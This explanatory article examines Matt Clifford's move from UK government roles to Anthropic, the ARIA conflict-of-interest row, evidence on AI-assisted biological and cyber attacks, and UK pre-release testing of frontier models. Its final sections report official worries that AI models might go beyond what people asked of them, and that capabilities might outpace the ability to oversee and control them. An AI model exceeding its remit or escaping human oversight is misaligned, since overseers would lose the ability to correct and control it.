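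Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said the focus "from the start has been on security". Most of its work had been on security, but AISI had also invited grant applications for research on social harms and demonstrated a model's class bias at Bletchley. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Meyer that the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". When the article appeared, the government had not said who would look at bias instead.

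Meyer thought that AISI also no longer seemed to be focusing on AI running out of control, though none of the official statements he quoted included such a change. He saw the new name as part of an effort to fall in line with Donald Trump's administration. Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, a successor to Bletchley, citing national security and concerns about global governance.

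Clifford was advising Starmer at the time, but ministers made the decision and he had not recommended it. In the plan, he had used the institute's old name and called for more research on society's resilience.

That day, the government also announced that it would work with Anthropic on using the company's AI model, Claude, in public services, and that it hoped to make similar deals with other developers. Clifford had recommended this kind of partnership.

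### The move to Anthropic

Clifford left Downing Street in mid-2025 and stayed on as chair of ARIA and his investment firm. According to Sifted, he said he intended to dedicate his career to "making AI go well for the UK and the world". On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America.

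In a post quoted by The Stack, Clifford wrote that the decisions that shape AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor". He added that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how their societies built and used AI, and that Anthropic took this seriously. He had described a similar worry about concentration to MPs in 2023. The view is also convenient for someone whose new job is to persuade foreign governments to work with one of the few companies at the frontier. Governments can have agency by using, testing and regulating an American company's models, and Anthropic can help them a good deal with that. They can also get it by having companies of their own, which Anthropic has little reason to want.

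Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group called The New Contract, found the words unconvincing. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, he argued that British start-ups would now compete for contracts against a lobbyist who had every important politician's phone number. Darling wrote that Clifford had got that access because he was supposed to champion those start-ups. Darling's group also found that more than a third of Sovereign AI funding had gone to companies whose ultimate owners were American.

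Darling was right about the access but less fair about the plan. Clifford never intended it to keep American companies out. He wanted Britain to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", and he listed Anthropic's London office among the country's strengths. Darling also called for a statutory cooling-off period for people who move from making policy to the companies it affects. Clifford had left Downing Street more than a year earlier, so a one-year ban would not have applied to him.

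Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA was the more pressing problem. Chi Onwurah, the MP who now led the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September that this created "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research that ARIA funded involved AI. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment officials had made and how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious to manage by recusal, which keeps the person out of the decisions concerned.

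Anthropic had already answered some of this. It told Figueiredo (2026), for *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, that Clifford would recuse himself where necessary, that ARIA and the business department had agreed to the arrangement, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided what to spend on each programme. Clifford had described ARIA the same way in September 2025, long before the dispute, when he told the committee, "The board does not get involved at the programme or project level."

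But a chair has other kinds of influence. At the same hearing, Clifford described the search for ARIA's next chief executive, the person who approves its programmes. Even after recusing himself, he would still know what he had learned about British companies. Darling pointed out that Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, including a biotech firm for a reported $400 million, so even research with no obvious connection to AI might interest Clifford's employer.

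ARIA's design made the concern harder to dismiss. Parliament had exempted it from freedom of information law, and it did not need the Treasury's approval for individual programmes. Those freedoms help it to take risks, but they also require the public to trust the people who run it. In the 2025 hearing, the MP Kit Malthouse had already raised a similar problem, asking what stopped ARIA's programme directors from going to work for organisations they had funded. Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, said the policy was still in development. Neither Onwurah nor Darling accused Clifford of misusing his position.

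Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He wrote that he wanted to make sure his new job "doesn't become a distraction from Aria's incredible work", in a post quoted in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). Onwurah called it the right decision but said that "important questions remain". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), but Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to go. Both accounts may be true, since Onwurah had made Clifford's position very awkward without asking him to resign.

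McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to her for the department on 18 September, writing that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. In August they had agreed that he would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help it. After he resigned, ministers asked him to stay until 6 November while they looked for a successor. Darling said the handover was six months, but it was two months according to the minister's letter.

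For those two months the department drew up a longer list of safeguards. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford could not use his position to raise the company's profile or help it raise money. He also had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions clashed with his duties as chair, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but also told officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts of interest. He did not answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict is too serious for recusal.

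## Whether the warning held up and whether his view changed

In June 2023, Clifford warned that by about June 2025 AI models would be able to help someone mount a biological or cyber attack that killed many people. His warning was about what the models could do, so it could have been right even if no such attack took place.

### What models could do by June 2025

The best evidence for Clifford's warning about biology came two weeks before the deadline. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted a biological or chemical weapon. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use the product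 to do severe biological harm.

A company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists, but other testers were also finding worrying things. The first full International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley under Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025. It concluded that new models could write instructions for making such weapons that were better than plans by people with a relevant PhD, but that it was much less clear how far this helped an attacker in practice. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that novices who used a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult piece of virology as novices who had only the internet.

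The most direct test of whether AI helps people carry out a plan, rather than just write one, went against Clifford. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 novices, which ran from June to August 2025. All of them attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, some with AI models and the internet and the rest with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, against nearly 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so a small benefit is still possible. Clifford had also never said how skilled an attacker he had in mind, and a trial of novices is little evidence of what a trained microbiologist could do with the same help.

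Clifford's warning about cyber attacks was early. AISI found that by 2025 models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. That was fast progress, but still far from an attack that kills people. The more alarming evidence came in 2026. In April Anthropic gave a new model, Mythos, only to selected organisations so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In September OpenAI released Astra, which it classifies as having "critical" cyber capability (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026).

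Attackers have tried to use these systems. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September, three months after Clifford's deadline. According to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the British prime minister told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may be because victims got better at spotting AI's involvement, but probably not all of it.

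There is no sign that anyone has used a model to carry out a biological or cyber attack that killed many people. Some people have used chatbots to prepare smaller attacks. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Prosecutors said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. In November 2026 ministers cited, as a recent example of harm, an attack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline.

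Clifford predicted fairly well what developers would have to guard against by mid-2025, but less well what an attacker could actually do. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should now prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Two-year warnings that keep being renewed deserve some suspicion, but this one starts from models that are far better at hacking than anything Clifford could have tried in 2023.

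### Why his emphasis changed

Clifford wrote less about the danger from AI after 2023, which is odd if that danger grew. By January 2025 he was writing about planning permission for data centres and no longer mentioned biological weapons. Three explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

**He came to think the risk was lower.** Clifford spent the summer of 2023 among people whose job was to test models. By November he was telling MPs that the risk from existing models was "relatively low", and a few months later he said he was no doomer. Looking closely and finding less risk than he had feared might well have led him to turn to economic growth.

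But he was talking about the models of the day, and he expected much more powerful ones within months. At that hearing, he said that investment in AI was growing exponentially, with "no sign of flattening off" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, transcript, 2023). His plan of January 2025 rested on the same expectation. The evidence on biology was also getting more worrying by then, so it would have been an odd time to become less concerned. To confirm this explanation, Clifford would have to say that the models had turned out less dangerous than he predicted on TalkTV, and preferably what had persuaded him.

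Clifford was given a different job. In 2023 Sunak wanted him to organise a safety summit, and in 2024 Peter Kyle wanted a plan for making the most of AI. Clifford had always believed in AI's benefits, mentioning them on TalkTV and telling MPs that AI was "not a doom and gloom story". His plan still covered safety, asking ministers to expand AISI and clarify how they would regulate frontier models.

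This explains most of what he left out of the plan, but it explains less well what he included. He wrote that the risks of doing too little were much greater than the risks of doing too much, which is itself a judgement about risk. He also proposed a body that could let companies test products against a regulator's wishes. Someone can believe that AI might help a terrorist and still want drone trials to go ahead, but they would normally explain how the two views fit together. To confirm that only his job had changed, Clifford would have to say that he stood by the 2023 warning and had left it out because Kyle had asked for something else.

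Bias is a useful test of how far Clifford's views moved with government policy. In 2023 he counted it as a safety risk, and he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that safety also included electoral interference and misinformation. In February 2025 ministers said that AISI would not focus on bias. This gave the institute a narrower remit than his 2023 definition of safety would have, but it is not evidence that his own view had changed. He could have supported the decision without contradicting himself, because he had told MPs that many of these risks were "exacerbated, rather than created, by AI". If AI only makes an old problem worse, an existing regulator might be the right body to deal with it. Clifford would have to say whether he still considers bias a safety issue and, if so, who should test for it.

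**Clifford's public statements followed his interests.** In 2023 his alarm matched what the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were saying. In 2025 his plan offered AI developers faster access to land, electricity and public contracts. In 2026 one of those developers, Anthropic, hired him. Tom Darling argued in openDemocracy that people who take such jobs become very rich, and that the public then no longer has to treat them as independent. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) cited Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, who thought that an official who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. The article also reported that ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so Clifford briefly chaired an organisation that was a customer of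 his employer.

His earlier writing is hard to explain this way, because he discussed loss of control in 2019, years before ChatGPT came out or Sunak took him on as an adviser. Anthropic is also an odd choice for someone who wants to play down the danger. In June 2026 the company renewed its call for a global pause in AI development, according to Chatham House. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on aligning AI with human intentions, went much further than Clifford's "not zero" in September, when he put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade at more than 10%, as Jones reported.

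If what Clifford says depends on who employs him, he should start to sound more worried. But self-interest can explain alarm in 2023, optimism in 2025 and alarm again in 2026, so that explanation is almost impossible to disprove. The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper. Clifford is unlikely ever to say that he changed his position to suit an employer. It would be more telling if he publicly defended something Anthropic had done that he would have criticised in 2023.

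The change of job is the best of the three explanations because it requires the least guesswork about his motives. But it does not rule out self-interest, because in 2025 his brief mostly matched the interests of the companies he knew.

### What happened to voluntary testing

Clifford had argued that people would only adopt AI if it was safe. If so, developers had a commercial reason to welcome government testers. Nobody could enforce their agreement to allow testing, but it built a good record after a slow start. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without first giving AISI access. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and by December 2025 AISI had tested more than thirty models.

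It faltered on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. On 9 September Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported for Semafor that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, and that people in Britain feared Washington would end up doing all such reviews. Jones wrote that Anthropic had never before bypassed AISI when releasing a model. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

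Clifford announced his new job the day after the launch. There is no evidence that he had any part in the decision.

Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out, beyond saying in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access. A fuller explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

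The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, yet AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the week after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American officials had finished with Astra sooner. Anthropic also had reason to be careful. In June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company had suspended them for everybody in response. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

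On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. He said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but he did not promise that this would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He did not make clear whether AISI would get to examine Mythos 5.1, which had already been in use for six weeks.

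In 2023 Clifford had worried about commercial pressure on testing, but this time the pressure came from a government. He had said that the testing agreement "asserts the role of the state", and had defended leaving China out on the grounds that the remaining countries had long co-operated on security. He did not consider what would happen if two of those countries wanted the same model and one could tell the company to wait. Chatham House had argued in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes would not make the United States better prepared for a global crisis caused by AI, and would leave everyone with less evidence.

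The events of 2026 give some support to his claim about adoption. After the June restrictions, Fable 5, which Anthropic said had stronger safeguards, went on general release on 1 July, while Mythos 5, which had weaker ones, remained limited to selected organisations. The safer product reached far more people, but this was because Anthropic and the American government held back the riskier one, not because customers rejected it.

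Safety and adoption look more like competing goals when nobody holds a product back. OpenAI gave Astra its "critical" rating and released it anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A developer in that position may want a reputation for safety but be unwilling to take an extra three months to earn it. Clifford's principle works best when someone outside the company can delay a release, and the agreement he helped to negotiate gave nobody that power.

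### The return to the language of control

British ministers were slow to resume talking about control. In late September Narayan said that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). He was most concerned about cyber attacks, followed by biological and chemical risks. He also worried about models going beyond what people had asked of them, but thought it took some severe leaps of logic to see that as a threat to humanity's existence. Clifford had ranked the risks in much the same way on TalkTV.

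Two months later, on 29 November, AISI's directors wrote with a different emphasis to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and Burnikell said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain whether AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

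Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. He added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own comment on the letter, but The Straits Times attributed them to AISI. The error is small, but it makes AISI sound more certain than it did in the passages Burnham read out, much as the headlines of June 2023 had made Clifford sound more certain than he was.

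"Humans must always retain control over AI systems," Burnham said in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wanted countries to agree on four things:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

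He hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also set up and chaired a cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Much of this was similar to what Clifford had said on TalkTV, where he called for control of these models. Like Clifford, Burnham insisted that it was not all doom, and he credited Sunak with setting up AISI.

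Burnham went further than Clifford in one respect. He told MPs that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". Testing before release, which Clifford recommended in 2023, can miss problems that start inside the company. Inspectors in the labs could catch these sooner if developers let them see enough. The Labour MP Liam Byrne doubted that developers would, telling Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that some people in the labs were worried and wanted governments to intervene.

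Other politicians wanted stricter rules, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a bill in September to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. The White House, by contrast, had reportedly warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but his statement did not require them to accept that help.
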